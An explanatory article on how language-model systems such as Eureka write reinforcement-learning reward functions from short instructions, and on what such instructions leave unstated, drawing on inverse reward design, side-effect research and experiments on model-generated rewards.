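# Short task descriptions and the rewards that language models write from them

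## How a written instruction becomes a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a formula called the reward function scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to score higher. Engineers use it to teach robots, mostly simulated ones, to walk, run and handle objects. For most of the field's history, specialists wrote reward functions by hand. Since 2023, researchers have passed much of that work to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which can write computer code from a request in plain English. A person types a sentence such as "make the humanoid run as fast as possible", the language model turns it into a reward function, and the robot trains on that function.

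The person who writes an instruction usually wants more than it says, such as a humanoid that stays on its feet. What happens to these unstated requirements depends on the system that turns the instruction into a reward function. Most later systems copy the design of *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which was built at Nvidia and three American universities. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calls Eureka "the canonical instance" of the technique.

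### Rewards, policies and simulators

In a standard beginner's problem, a cart moves along a track with a pole hinged on top. Four numbers describe the situation at any instant: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast the pole is tipping. The learner (the "agent") has one control, a push on the cart. A policy is the rule that turns the four numbers into a push. A reward function takes the same numbers and returns a score for that instant. One suitable reward is minus the square of the pole's angle, which is zero when the pole is upright and drops as it leans. Training starts from a policy that pushes more or less at random and shifts it, over many attempts, towards the pushes that led to more reward.

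The algorithm looks for a policy that maximises the expected value of the sum R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …, where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes early reward count for more than late reward. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLREF* that R is the only part of this sum specific to the task, and conclude that the choice of reward entirely determines the behaviour. "Entirely" is a bit strong, since the same reward can train very different policies under different algorithm settings. But a requirement left out of R cannot directly influence the training.

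Nearly all of this happens in a simulator, a program that computes how bodies move under the laws of physics. Eureka used Isaac Gym, which runs many copies of a robot at once on graphics chips and can speed up training by up to a thousandfold. A simulator also tracks the exact state of every joint and object, so a reward function can be a few lines of code that refer to those values by name.

### Why the reward differs from the goal

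The simplest reward, given only for success, mostly fails. A robot arm moving at random will almost never open a cabinet, so a reward given only for an open cabinet leaves the algorithm with almost nothing to learn from. Even a measure of success that varies smoothly can provide too little guidance. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a four-legged "ant" robot trained directly on its forward progress scored 0.14, against 6.75 with a reward written by experts. For a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation, the scores were 0.04 and 8.56.

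Experts therefore write "dense" rewards, which give partial credit for intermediate steps such as getting the gripper near the handle. They find these rewards hard to design. Ma and colleagues cite a survey of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners in which 92% said they design rewards by manual trial and error and 89% said the results were sub-optimal.

One formula is used to train the agent and another to judge it. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) calls the second the fitness function and uses a toy world to show how much the two can differ. The agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It earns a point of fitness for every time step in which it is not hungry. Water earns nothing, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. Rewarding the agent only for being fed, as the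 fitness function does, worked very poorly. The best reward function gave the agent −0.01 when it was only hungry and −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty, and every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had a similar penalty for thirst. A good reward can therefore contain terms that the goal lacks, so an unrequested term does not prove that the reward is mistaken.

### The reward design problem

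Ma and colleagues took over this set-up and adapted it to language models. Their version has these parts:

- an instruction l, a short text that describes the task;
- the environment M, which consists of the possible situations, the possible actions and the rules that lead from one situation to the next, all given as code;
- a training algorithm A, which takes M and a reward function R and returns a policy;
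- a fitness function F, which takes a policy and returns a single number.

The problem is to find reward code R that maximizes F(A(M, R)), the score on F of the policy trained with R.

That expression does not include the instruction l. The instruction is an input to the search and the language model's main source of information about the task, but F alone measures success. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) later changed this by using a scoring function that takes both the policy and the instruction and measures how well the policy fits the instruction.

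### What the model receives

Eureka's prompt first gives the language model the role of a "reward engineer" whose reward function should help the agent learn the task described in text. It then contains the instruction, part of the simulator's code and some formatting tips.

The instructions are short. For a robot arm in front of a cabinet, the whole text is "To open the cabinet door". For the ant, which has eight motors and sixty numbers describing its situation, it is "To make the ant run forward as fast as possible". Ma and colleagues used the official descriptions from the benchmarks (public sets of test tasks) wherever those existed. Twenty of their 29 tasks, all for a pair of robot hands, have longer descriptions. Some are a paragraph long, though much of the extra length describes the scene.

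The code is also an excerpt, which a script extracts from the part of the simulator that computes the agent's observations. This is partly to save money and space in the prompt and partly to keep the simulator's internals out of it. For the humanoid, the excerpt includes the position, rotation and speed of the torso, the angles and forces at the joints, and the motor commands. The prompt strictly limits the reward to variables from this code. If a designer cares about something that no variable records, such as noise, the reward can at best use a stand-in for it.

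The prompt doesn't include the formula for F. The model learns about F only from the scores its rewards receive.

### The loop

From there Eureka runs as follows.

1. The language model writes 16 candidate reward functions, each independently of the others. Some of them crash. Sixteen is enough that, in every environment Ma and colleagues tried, at least one ran in the first round.
2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each candidate that runs.
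3. F scores the policies, and the candidate with the highest-scoring policy wins the round.
4. A script summarises the winner's training as text. For each term of the reward it lists the values at regular points during training, with the maximum, mean and minimum, and it does the same for F and for the length of the attempts. Ma and colleagues call this "reward reflection".
5. The summary goes back to the language model together with the winning code and some advice: rewrite everything if success stays near zero, rescale or drop a term whose value hardly moves, shrink a term that dwarfs the rest. The model then writes 16 new candidates.

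This repeats for five rounds, and the whole procedure is run five times from scratch for each task. This produces up to 400 reward functions from a one-sentence instruction, and Eureka keeps the one that scores best on F. The prompt keeps only the latest round's best reward function and its summary, so the model has no record of earlier rounds. In this standard version, no person or model looks at a rollout (a recorded run of the trained policy), and the language model receives information about the robot's behaviour only as columns of numbers.

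The numbers in the summary do help. When Ma and colleagues cut it down to the values of F alone, the average score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%.

One round on the humanoid shows how the model revises a reward. The instruction was "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and the winning reward of round two had two terms, exp(forward speed) and exp(torso height). During training the speed term climbed from about 1 to 204, while the height term stayed near 3.3. The score F peaked at 3.79. The model wrote in its reply that the height term was having little effect. It divided speed by 5 and height by 10 inside the exponentials, and added a penalty that grows with the size of the motor commands to save energy, though the instruction mentions neither energy nor torso height. The rescaling makes sense because, at the speeds the robot had reached, it would reduce the ratio of the speed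 term to the height term from roughly sixty to one to under three to one. The next score was 4.37.

### How well it works, and what has changed since

Eureka's rewards beat the expert-written ones on 83% of the 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalised scale. If anything, the comparison favoured the experts, because the training settings had been tuned to suit their rewards. The comparison used F, the benchmark's own score, so "human-level reward design" in the paper's subtitle means that policies trained on Eureka's rewards do as well on F as policies trained on a human expert's reward.

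The 2023 systems, Eureka and *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), ran on GPT-4. Newer systems keep the same structure but change the model and improve the search. Gao and colleagues reuse Eureka's instructions, fitness functions and opening prompt, but their search can return to earlier candidates, whereas Eureka always continues from the latest winner. Liu and colleagues use DeepSeek-V4-Flash and store the individual terms of successful rewards to recombine them. Lee and colleagues use GPT-5 and keep the five rounds, but have a vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, view the rollouts and pick the winner.

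The choice of language model matters a lot. Gao and colleagues reran Eureka on seven tasks and scored it on a scale where 0 is the result of training on F directly and 1 is the result of training on the expert's reward. Eureka averaged 0.63 with the small GPT-4o-mini and 2.00 with GPT-4o, although even with GPT-4o it scored slightly below the expert's reward on the ant and the humanoid.

### Intent, instruction, reward and fitness

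Four different things so far describe "the task", and they are easy to confuse. The cabinet shows them side by side.

| | Where it comes from | In the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's intent | The person, mostly unwritten | An open cabinet, with the furniture and the robot undamaged, and whatever else the person would complain about if it went wrong |
| Instruction | The benchmark's description | "To open the cabinet door" |
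| Generated reward | The language model | Credit for a gripper near the handle, for fingers near the handle, and for how far the cabinet has opened |
| Fitness function | The benchmark's code | 1 if the cabinet has opened past 0.39 on the simulator's scale, otherwise 0 |

The entry for intent uses an example from Xie and colleagues, who explain why people rarely state precisely what they want in one go. Someone who tells a robot to open a cabinet may not specify that it should pull the handle rather than the edge of the door, though pulling the handle is less likely to damage the furniture or the robot.

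The generated reward in the table comes from Eureka, and it far outscored the expert's version on F. It seems closer to the intent than the instruction or the fitness function because it mentions the handle. However, each of its two handle terms can contribute at most 1, while the opening term, exp(20 × opening), is about 2,400 at the point where F counts the cabinet as open. The handle terms can guide the arm to the right place early in training, but they would do almost nothing to hold it there if a rougher grip opened the cabinet further.

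*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists three requirements for generated reward code: it must compile, run, and accurately reflect the original intent. A computer can quickly check the first two, but Eureka can assess the third only through its fitness function, F. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not fully align with what people want, which is one reason they also built a variant that replaces the automatic summary with a person's written comments.

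## What a short instruction leaves out

People leave things out of instructions because they expect the listener to fill them in. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot told to "prepare an apple", which has to work out whether to wash it, whether to cut it and where to put it.

People omit more from their instructions when the task is longer. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) showed 50 people demonstrations of 15 robot tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. Xu and Wu listed every action, object and destination in each task, then counted how many the instructions covered. Instructions for one-step tasks averaged 9.1 words and covered 95% of the list. Instructions for tasks with three or more steps averaged 15.8 words and covered 74%. The share of items that people named outright fell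 much further, from 89% to 27%. The listener had to get the rest from the scene, for example by seeing that "the yellow fruit" is a banana.

These figures understate the gap for reward design, because an instruction could score 100% on this measure and still not specify how gently the robot should move or what it must not knock over.

### Six kinds of omission

*LHAW* (2026) studies missing information in long tasks for AI agents and sorts it into four groups: goal, constraint, input and context. A finer division is more useful for reward functions, because each kind of omission leaves a different gap in the code.

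- Which object the speaker means. A robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and someone tells it to "stay away". From what? Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, had GPT-4o pick out which of the 19 numbers describing this scene mattered for a command. About 79% of its picks were right when the command was complete, and 53% when the command lacked either the object ("Stay away") or the relation ("Table").
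- The manner of acting. "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible" leaves open what the running should look like. Ma and colleagues give "running with natural gait" as an example of something that is also hard to write into a fitness function.
- Things to leave alone. An instruction to carry a box across a room does not list the furniture.
- How to trade one goal against another. One of Eureka's instructions asks a four-legged robot to follow target speeds for moving and for turning. The robot may not manage both at once. The benchmark's score adds the two errors together, so one unit of turning error costs as much as one unit of movement error, but the instruction contains no such exchange rate.
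- Numerical thresholds. Another Eureka task asks a pair of robot hands to "hold and swing the cup together". The benchmark counts this as done when the cup is within 0.785 radians (45 degrees) of a target rotation. Nobody could get that number from the sentence.
- The conditions of deployment. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, point out that a cleaning robot's strategies for an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. "Clean up the mess" fits both places.

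Longer instructions help with some of these more than others, and trade-offs seem especially hard to convey. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) gave people a set of flight preferences and had them describe the flights they wanted to a partner who couldn't see those preferences. Some tried to describe everything at once, with remarks such as "i prefer delta if affordable and low layovers". Lin and colleagues note that the trade-offs were still ambiguous, because the partner could not tell how much more the person would pay for one fewer layover.

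Plenty of omissions do no harm, though. *LHAW* rates each piece of missing information on how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it, and an omission needs to be both critical and hard to guess before it causes real trouble. Current models guess well on simple tasks. In *OpenRUA* (2026), Chu, Barr and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 control of simulated robots with a one-sentence task, no access to the benchmark's success test, and the advice to verify the result its own way. It passed the hidden test in 99% of trials on a set of seven manipulation tasks. A block that is properly stacked will satisfy almost any threshold for "stacked". (The model was writing control programs here, not reward functions, so nothing was pushing the robot towards the edge of what the test allowed.)

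### The vase

Unlike a listener, a reward function can't fill in what a short instruction leaves out. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot rewarded only for moving a box from one side of a room to the other. A vase of water stands in its path, and going around it takes slightly longer, so the robot will probably knock the vase over.

Anything the reward function leaves out adds zero to the total score, so an agent maximising that score will accept any amount of damage for any gain in speed, however small. Amodei and colleagues write that an objective of this sort may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the electrical sockets and the walls would need penalties too, and it may not be feasible to list every possible disruption. They argue that the designer should have formalised something closer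 to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) tries to replace the list of side effects to avoid with a general rule. The agent earns extra reward for staying able to do other tasks later, with every possible end state treated as an equally likely future task. The agent can't put flowers in a broken vase, so breaking one reduces its reward even though nobody mentioned vases.

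The basic version of this rule gives the agent a reason to take food away from a person who is eating, because eating the food also rules out future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues fixed this by counting only the future tasks that would have remained possible if the agent had followed a default course, such as doing nothing. The fix worked in small grid worlds. Someone still has to define "doing nothing", which is hard when a robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

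A person who says "move the box" without mentioning the vase still cares about the vase, and any human helper would walk around it. The vase argument therefore doesn't apply directly to sentences. Indifference appears only when someone turns the sentence into a formula with no term for the vase.

Yet researchers have sometimes had good reason to assume that speakers don't care about what they leave out. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) describes a program that learns from teachers' comments such as "pink circles". After each comment, the program lowers the importance of every feature the teacher didn't mention, on the principle that speakers mention what is relevant. Xu, Yang and colleagues instead assume that speakers leave out what listeners can fill in for themselves. Both principles go back to the philosopher Paul Grice, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether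 the unmentioned vase matters.

How to interpret an omission depends on why the speaker left the thing out. A teacher commenting on coloured shapes could have named squares as easily as circles, so not naming squares is informative. The owner of the vase didn't mention it because they never imagined having to. A listener can't tell these cases apart from the words alone, but knowing the situation in which the person chose them can help.

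### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for rewards that people write by hand. In its running example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward that works well for the dirt paths and lawns she has in mind, but the robot then encounters lava, which she never thought about.

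Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat Alice's written reward, the "proxy", as evidence about her true reward and not as its definition. Write r̃ for the proxy, r\* for the true reward and M for the environment that she designed the proxy for. Bayes' rule gives

P(r\* | r̃, M) ∝ P(r̃ | r\*, M) × P(r\*)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor is the prior, the probability of each possible true reward before anyone sees the proxy. The middle factor is the likelihood: how probable it is that someone who wants r\* would write r̃ for use in M. They model it as

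P(r̃ | r\*, M) ∝ exp(β × E[r\*(ξ)])

Here ξ is one run of an agent that pursues r̃ in M, r\*(ξ) is that run's score on the true reward, and E is the average over such runs. The number β measures the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer picks proxies at random, so the proxy gives no evidence about the true reward. As β grows, the designer becomes more likely to pick a proxy that produces the behaviour she wants in M.

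Two candidates for Alice's true reward might agree on dirt, grass and the target, but one gives lava −10 and the other gives it 0. M has no lava, so both give every run in M the same score, and the proxy is equally likely under either one. Seeing the proxy therefore doesn't change the prior odds between them, so although it is good evidence about the true reward for grass, it is no evidence about the true reward for lava.

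Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot draw a sample of candidate rewards from the posterior (the updated probabilities) and choose the path with the best worst-case score across that sample. Some of the sampled rewards penalized lava heavily, so the robot went around it.

The tests used grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. In the harder version, the robot received no terrain labels, only 50 numbers for each cell that varied with the terrain. The proxy reward came from a linear fit to 1,000 examples of the known terrain types, scored at +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The tests measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. A robot that optimized the proxy directly often drove into lava, while the robot that used the posterior avoided it without having been told that lava existed.

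Both robots did worse when the proxy used a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava, and it had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava cell as the target. Generated rewards have a similar limit, because no choice of weights will protect the vase if no variable in the simulator's code records it.

This small experiment used a simulated designer and rewards that are simple weighted sums, so it supports the principle more than any particular method. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also say that a cautious robot that avoids everything its designer did not foresee will avoid good things too, such as a pot of gold.

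### When a language model writes the reward

When a language model writes the reward, the evidence of what the person wants is a sentence instead of a formula. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to evidence of this kind. In its model, a speaker knows which mushrooms are tasty and which are toxic, and picks the sentence that will earn the listener the most reward. Simulated speakers who considered only the patch of mushrooms in front of them often named a mushroom to pick, while those who considered many future patches described features, such as which colours to avoid.

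The listener can reason backwards from the sentence to the reward, but has to guess how far ahead the speaker was thinking. When the listener overestimated this, it read too much into the sentence and did worse than one that took the words literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could assume that M was known, but for a sentence it usually isn't. Whoever typed "run as fast as possible" may have been picturing an empty simulated track or a corridor with people in it.

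The larger change is that someone else now writes the formula. Alice chose her reward with her own goal in mind and could check the behaviour it produced. A language model has the sentence, the environment code and its general knowledge, and fills in the rest with what Xu, Yang and colleagues call "generic priors", meaning assumptions about people at large and not about this person. (Which assumptions models make in practice is the subject of the next section.) If l is the instruction and R the first reward that the model generates from it, then

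P(r\* | l, R) = P(r\* | l)

Once you know the sentence, the code adds no information about what the person who wrote the sentence wants, even though the code is much more detailed. In Eureka, for example, GPT-4 added a penalty on motor effort to the humanoid's reward. That penalty is evidence about what GPT-4 associates with running, whereas it would be decent evidence that Alice cares about energy if she had written it herself. Later rounds do bring in some outside information through the fitness function, but for the humanoid that function measures only forward progress.

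### One sentence, two readings

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much the model's assumptions can matter. Suppose the person has one of two intents:

- A: run fast, with any gait.
- B: run fast, with a natural gait.

Someone with intent A will probably type "run as fast as possible", so we can assume that sentence has a probability of 0.9 under A. Someone with intent B might add "naturally", but often won't, because it seems obvious that nobody wants a humanoid that flails. We can therefore assume the same sentence without it has a probability of 0.6 under B.

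Next comes the prior. A model that thinks people nearly always want natural movement might put 0.9 on B before reading anything. After reading the sentence, its probability for B is

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.54 / 0.63 ≈ 0.86

A model that starts with no view either way, at 0.5, gets

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40

So one model should write a gait term and the other should leave it out, even though both read the same sentence and have the same understanding of how people talk. The sentence multiplies the odds of B by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, for both models, but they start with different priors. A model ends up favouring B if its prior probability for B was above 0.6, and A if it was below.

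The result also depends on how often people with intent B leave the gait unmentioned. If nearly all of them would add "naturally", giving the bare sentence a probability of only 0.05 under B, even the model with the 0.9 prior would lower its probability for B to about 0.33. These numbers illustrate the earlier disagreement over Grice's principles, because an omission is strong evidence of indifference only if people who cared would have mentioned the omitted detail.

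Whichever intent the model chooses, it writes one reward function, and the file looks equally definite whether the probability of that intent was 0.86 or 0.60. The discarded probability can affect which reward is better. Suppose the natural gait is 10% slower, so it is worth 0.9 to a person with intent A and 1 to a person with intent B, while the ungainly gait is worth 1 to the first person and 0 to the second. If the probability of B is 0.40, training for A, the more likely intent, gives an expected value of 0.6, while training for B gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94. Training for the less likely intent is better here, but a system that keeps only its best guess about the intent cannot find that out.

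Eureka's 16 candidate rewards per round could roughly show the different ways to read the instruction, since some might include a gait term. But Eureka selects the reward that trains the fastest humanoid, so that variety is lost by the end of the round.

### What it would cost to keep the uncertainty

The most obvious difficulty is the amount of computation. Six omissions with two plausible readings each make 64 combinations. A single run of Eureka took Ma and colleagues up to a day on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors, so a separate run for each combination could take that machine two months. Exact inference also takes a lot of computation, because the likelihood in inverse reward design requires working out the agent's behaviour under every proxy that the designer might have written. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) normally worked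 with a million possible true rewards but had to cut them to ten thousand to run the full method for comparison.

A sentence also needs a different likelihood, because someone has to estimate how often people with each intent would choose those words. The 0.9 and the 0.6 were estimates of this kind. The list of candidate intents must contain something close to the true one. If no human or model thinks of gait as a possible concern, even careful updating won't recover it.

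Planning for the worst case across many readings can also make a robot slow or timid. In the running example, a person with intent A loses a tenth of the speed. That is a small loss, but it might not be small with a dozen hedges at once.

Instead of hedging, a system can gather more information. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) describes a robot that keeps a probability distribution over what would count as success and updates it by exploring. This suits missing details that the robot can learn from its surroundings, such as which object the speaker means. Exploring a simulator can't reveal whether someone cares about gait, so there the system has to ask, which takes up the person's time and requires a model that can choose useful questions. Models are not yet good at this. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), Dai,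 He and colleagues gave models ambiguous requests in shopping, coding and professional work, and let them question a simulated user before acting. On average, the models recovered the intended task only 22–32% of the time, and they often failed because they acted too early.

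## How a language model fills in what was not said

In most reward-writing systems, the language model receives the instruction once, with no follow-up questions to the user, and has to fill in the rest. Its default reading is the set of assumptions it makes where the instruction is vague or incomplete. These assumptions can come from the environment code, reward functions in its training data, advice in the prompt, or general knowledge of people and the world. Several of these sources can shape a single line of code, and a reader can't tell from the line which ones did.

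### Where default readings come from

The environment code most strongly influences what a language model adds to a short task description. Ma and colleagues show a reward that Eureka wrote for a robot hand turning an object to a target orientation. After revision, the reward has a term for the remaining rotation, a term for having a fingertip near the object, and a penalty on how fast the object spins. The task is only to reach the orientation, but the code excerpt listed fingertip positions and the object's spin, and the reward used both.

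This dependence is also a limit, because under Eureka's prompt the reward can't include a wish that matches no variable in the excerpt. Under a looser prompt, a model may invent the variable. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for small grid-world games and found that some of the rewards read fields the game did not supply. When the prompt listed every field and action, the accepted rewards no longer read missing fields.

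The spin penalty also shows why a term's name is weak evidence of what it does. The penalty is zero up to a spin of 0.5 and 0.2 × exp(−5 × (spin − 0.5)) above that. It is about 0.12 at a spin of 0.6 but about 0.001 at 1.5. The hand therefore loses much more reward for spinning just above the threshold than for spinning fast, which is the opposite of what the name suggests.

Published reward code is a second likely source. The standard running tasks for MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, reward forward speed, add a bonus for every step the robot stays up, and subtract a penalty for motor effort. GPT-4's reward for the Eureka humanoid ended up with speed, torso height and a motor penalty, which is close to the same recipe. Ma and colleagues note that their benchmarks came out around or after GPT-4's knowledge cut-off of September 2021, so its training data probably included little about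 those particular tasks. That makes it unlikely that GPT-4 copied a specific file, but running robots had been standard test problems for years by then, so it could still have followed a pattern common in older reward code.

Advice in the prompt can make a large difference even when it isn't about what the user wants. Eureka's tips are generic. For example, the model must return each term of the reward separately, which presumably nudges it towards sums of several named terms. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of such advice with two versions of their system. In both, Haiku revised its rewards after seeing the same kinds of training scores, but only one prompt included a list of common mistakes in reward design. On a grid game called KeyCorridor, the average success rate was 11.5% without the list and 70.7% with it. On another game, DoorKey, the rates were 68.6% and 87.6%, but with about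 ten runs each, that gap could be chance.

A language model fills the remaining gaps with general knowledge. In the 2023 paper *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues told a simulated robot dog that it was early morning and that it should head towards the sun. The robot should face east, as a person would also conclude, but the model can't get that from the variables or from coding habits.

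### A template with blanks

In Eureka, the model fills in all of these details in a single reply. Yu and colleagues split the work between two prompts, so an outsider can see what the model added. In response to the first, GPT-4 expands the instruction into a description of the motion, using a fixed template. The template's sentences have slots for numbers, such as the height of the torso, each with a default. In response to the second, GPT-4 turns the completed description into code that sets the reward.

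The reward has the form

R = −(w₁r₁² + w₂r₂² + …)

where each r is the gap between a measured quantity and its target, such as the torso's actual height minus the height it should have, and each w is a weight. GPT-4 chooses the targets and can switch terms off. Yu and colleagues chose the list of terms and the default weights. (Their system doesn't train a policy. A planner works out, many times a second, which movements will score best.)

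One instruction was "Make the robot stand upright on two back feet like a human." The table lists what the resulting code contained, and the user supplied none of the values.

| Setting | Value | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Torso height | 0.65 m | A rule in the first prompt gives this height for standing on two feet |
| Torso pitch | 90° | "Upright", plus the same rule's mention of a vertical body |
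| Torso roll | 0° | The template's default |
| Position | x = 0, y = 0 | The template's default |
| Heading | 0, meaning east | The first direction on the template's list |
| Height of back feet | 0 m | "On two back feet" |
| Height of front feet | 0.65 m | GPT-4's own choice |
| Duration | 2 s | The code's default |

The user also did not specify the weights, and GPT-4 did not choose them. By default, they are 1.0 for torso height, 0.6 for pitch, 0.3 for heading and 2 for the height of each foot. They determine how much of one error is worth accepting to reduce another.

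Only the pitch and the back feet follow fairly directly from the sentence. The torso height also follows if you know the size of the robot. The heading doesn't follow from the sentence, because nobody asked for the robot to face east, but this reward is still lower if the robot stands perfectly and faces west.

This error differs from the one in the vase example, where the designer didn't mention the vase, so the reward gave it zero weight and the robot was indifferent to it. Here, the model filled in a preference that nobody holds because a slot in the template needed a value. The second prompt even has a rule to use best judgement when unsure and never to enter "None", although the code uses "None" to switch off several of its terms. GPT-4 sensibly broke that rule in places.

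The user's next message said that the front paws didn't need to be at a certain height, and GPT-4 deleted those two targets. Then the user asked for a moonwalk. GPT-4 set a backward speed of 0.2 m/s, with the back feet stepping once every two seconds, rising 10 cm and swinging backwards by 20 cm. The user explained that in a moonwalk the feet swing as if the robot were walking forwards, and asked for 0.5 m/s. GPT-4 reversed the swing and changed the speed. After four messages, the user had given only one measurement, 0.5 m/s. People correct the defaults that they can see going wrong and leave the rest, so the stepping rate, the 10 cm rise and the eastward heading stayed in the reward.

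The template did make GPT-4 more consistent. Yu and colleagues print three samples of the code for standing up, all with the same targets. They also print two samples from a version without the first step. Both set the torso at 0.6 m and the front feet at 0.3 m, but one sets the pitch at 90° and the other at 0°, which is a horizontal body. Some of the improvement comes from the hint of the 0.65 m figure and the vertical body, which only the first prompt includes.

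The template also added steps that users leave out. When the task was to open a drawer, the version without the template often rewarded only an open drawer and left out moving the hand to the handle. Yu and colleagues report that the full system could handle 90% of 17 tasks, against 50% for a system in which GPT-4 called ready-made movements. However, a person has to write a new template for each type of robot, and that person's idea of what matters about a motion becomes part of every reward.

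### Words with a textbook meaning

Sometimes an instruction names a concept that has an established definition. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, tested whether the name alone is enough. Their model, a version of GPT-3, read a description of an outcome and judged whether the outcome met the objective. It wrote no code; a program turned its answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

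They used four classic two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with four possible outcomes. There were four objectives:

- total welfare, the largest sum of the players' rewards (roughly what a utilitarian would want);
- equality, the same reward for both;
- Rawlsian fairness, the largest possible reward for whoever gets least;
- Pareto-optimality, where no player can gain without the other losing.

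The prompt contained no examples and required the model to define the objective and reason step by step before choosing outcomes. An answer counted as correct only if it included no wrong outcome. A prompt that named no objective did little better than guessing, and naming the objective raised accuracy by 48% on average. Agents trained on the model's judgements then chose a correct outcome every time for total welfare and equality, and 75% of the time for the other two objectives. The agents' task was easier than the model's because they needed to find only one correct outcome.

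GPT-3 defined three of the objectives correctly but described Rawlsian fairness as the minimum a player could get while the other player maximises their own reward. Kwon and colleagues call this definition partially correct. A Prisoner's Dilemma with invented payoffs shows how much the error could matter. Suppose both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Mutual cooperation is the Rawlsian outcome because it gives the worse-off player the most, 3. Under GPT-3's definition, each player guards against a selfish opponent, which points to mutual defection and a reward of 1 each.

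Accuracy also fell for most objectives when Kwon and colleagues shuffled which payoffs went with which actions, and the gain from naming the objective shrank to 36%. The concepts hadn't changed, so a model that applied their definitions should have done equally well. The researchers suspect that GPT-3 had seen the standard versions of these games in training and was partly relying on memory.

For words without a textbook definition, the prompt to GPT-3 included examples. An agent called Alice negotiated with a partner, Bob, over books, hats and balls, in a style that was "versatile", "push-over", "competitive" or "stubborn". The prompt contained three past negotiations, each with a yes or no for whether Alice had shown the style and a short explanation. Agents trained on GPT-3's labels were on average 46% more accurate than agents whose reward came from a small model trained on the same three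 examples, and only 4% less accurate than agents trained on the true reward. For "versatile", GPT-3's labels were no better than the small model's.

Labelling accuracy depended heavily on the explanations, and their quality mattered more than the choice between synonyms. In a simpler game about splitting money, removing the explanation from a single example cut accuracy by about 32%. Accuracy hardly changed when Kwon and colleagues replaced "stubborn" with "headstrong", "obstinate" or the rare "froward".

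Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy against definitions that they chose and did not show to the model. They defined "competitive", for instance, as getting more points than Bob. That is a reasonable reading, but someone who asks for a competitive negotiator may just want as many points as possible. Under their definition, Alice is competitive if she gets 6 points and Bob gets 5, but not if she gets 8 and he gets 9, though most people would rather have 8 points than 6.

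A model could be said to have a standard reading of a word if it gives the same answer each time, if it gives the same answer for synonyms, or if its answer matches what most speakers mean. A consistent model can still disagree with everyone who uses the word. Its reading of "Rawlsian" can be checked against a textbook, but only the person who said "competitive" can settle what they meant. In a small trial by Kwon and colleagues, ten people each chose a negotiating style, picked three example negotiations and labelled them by their own understanding of the style. They rated the resulting agents 3.7 out of 5 for matching the style, against 1.6 for agents trained on the reversed labels. This supports using examples to convey a personal meaning, but it doesn't show what GPT-3 would have assumed from the word alone.

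### The same instruction, sampled again

A language model given the same instruction repeatedly often writes quite different rewards, which suggests that it has no single settled reading of the instruction. The clearest numbers come from Wang and colleagues, who used the game DoorKey, in which an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They had Haiku write ten rewards from the same prompt and trained an agent on each, holding the randomness of training fixed. The agents' success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points. When they trained ten agents on just one of these rewards and let the randomness vary, the standard deviation was 0.3 points.

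A spread of 47.5 on a scale from 0 to 100 is possible only if most of the rewards either nearly always worked or nearly always failed. One reward that failed on this game gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles to collect it and reached the goal about 5% of the time.

A second experiment tested every combination of five rewards and five training seeds. On DoorKey, the choice of reward accounted for 96% of the variation in success, with an uncertainty range of 66% to 100%. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that already has a detailed reward, the figure was 7%, but the uncertainty range is too wide for the estimate to be of much use. Which reward the model happens to write seems to matter most when the game gives a reward only at the end and the generated reward has to supply all the guidance.

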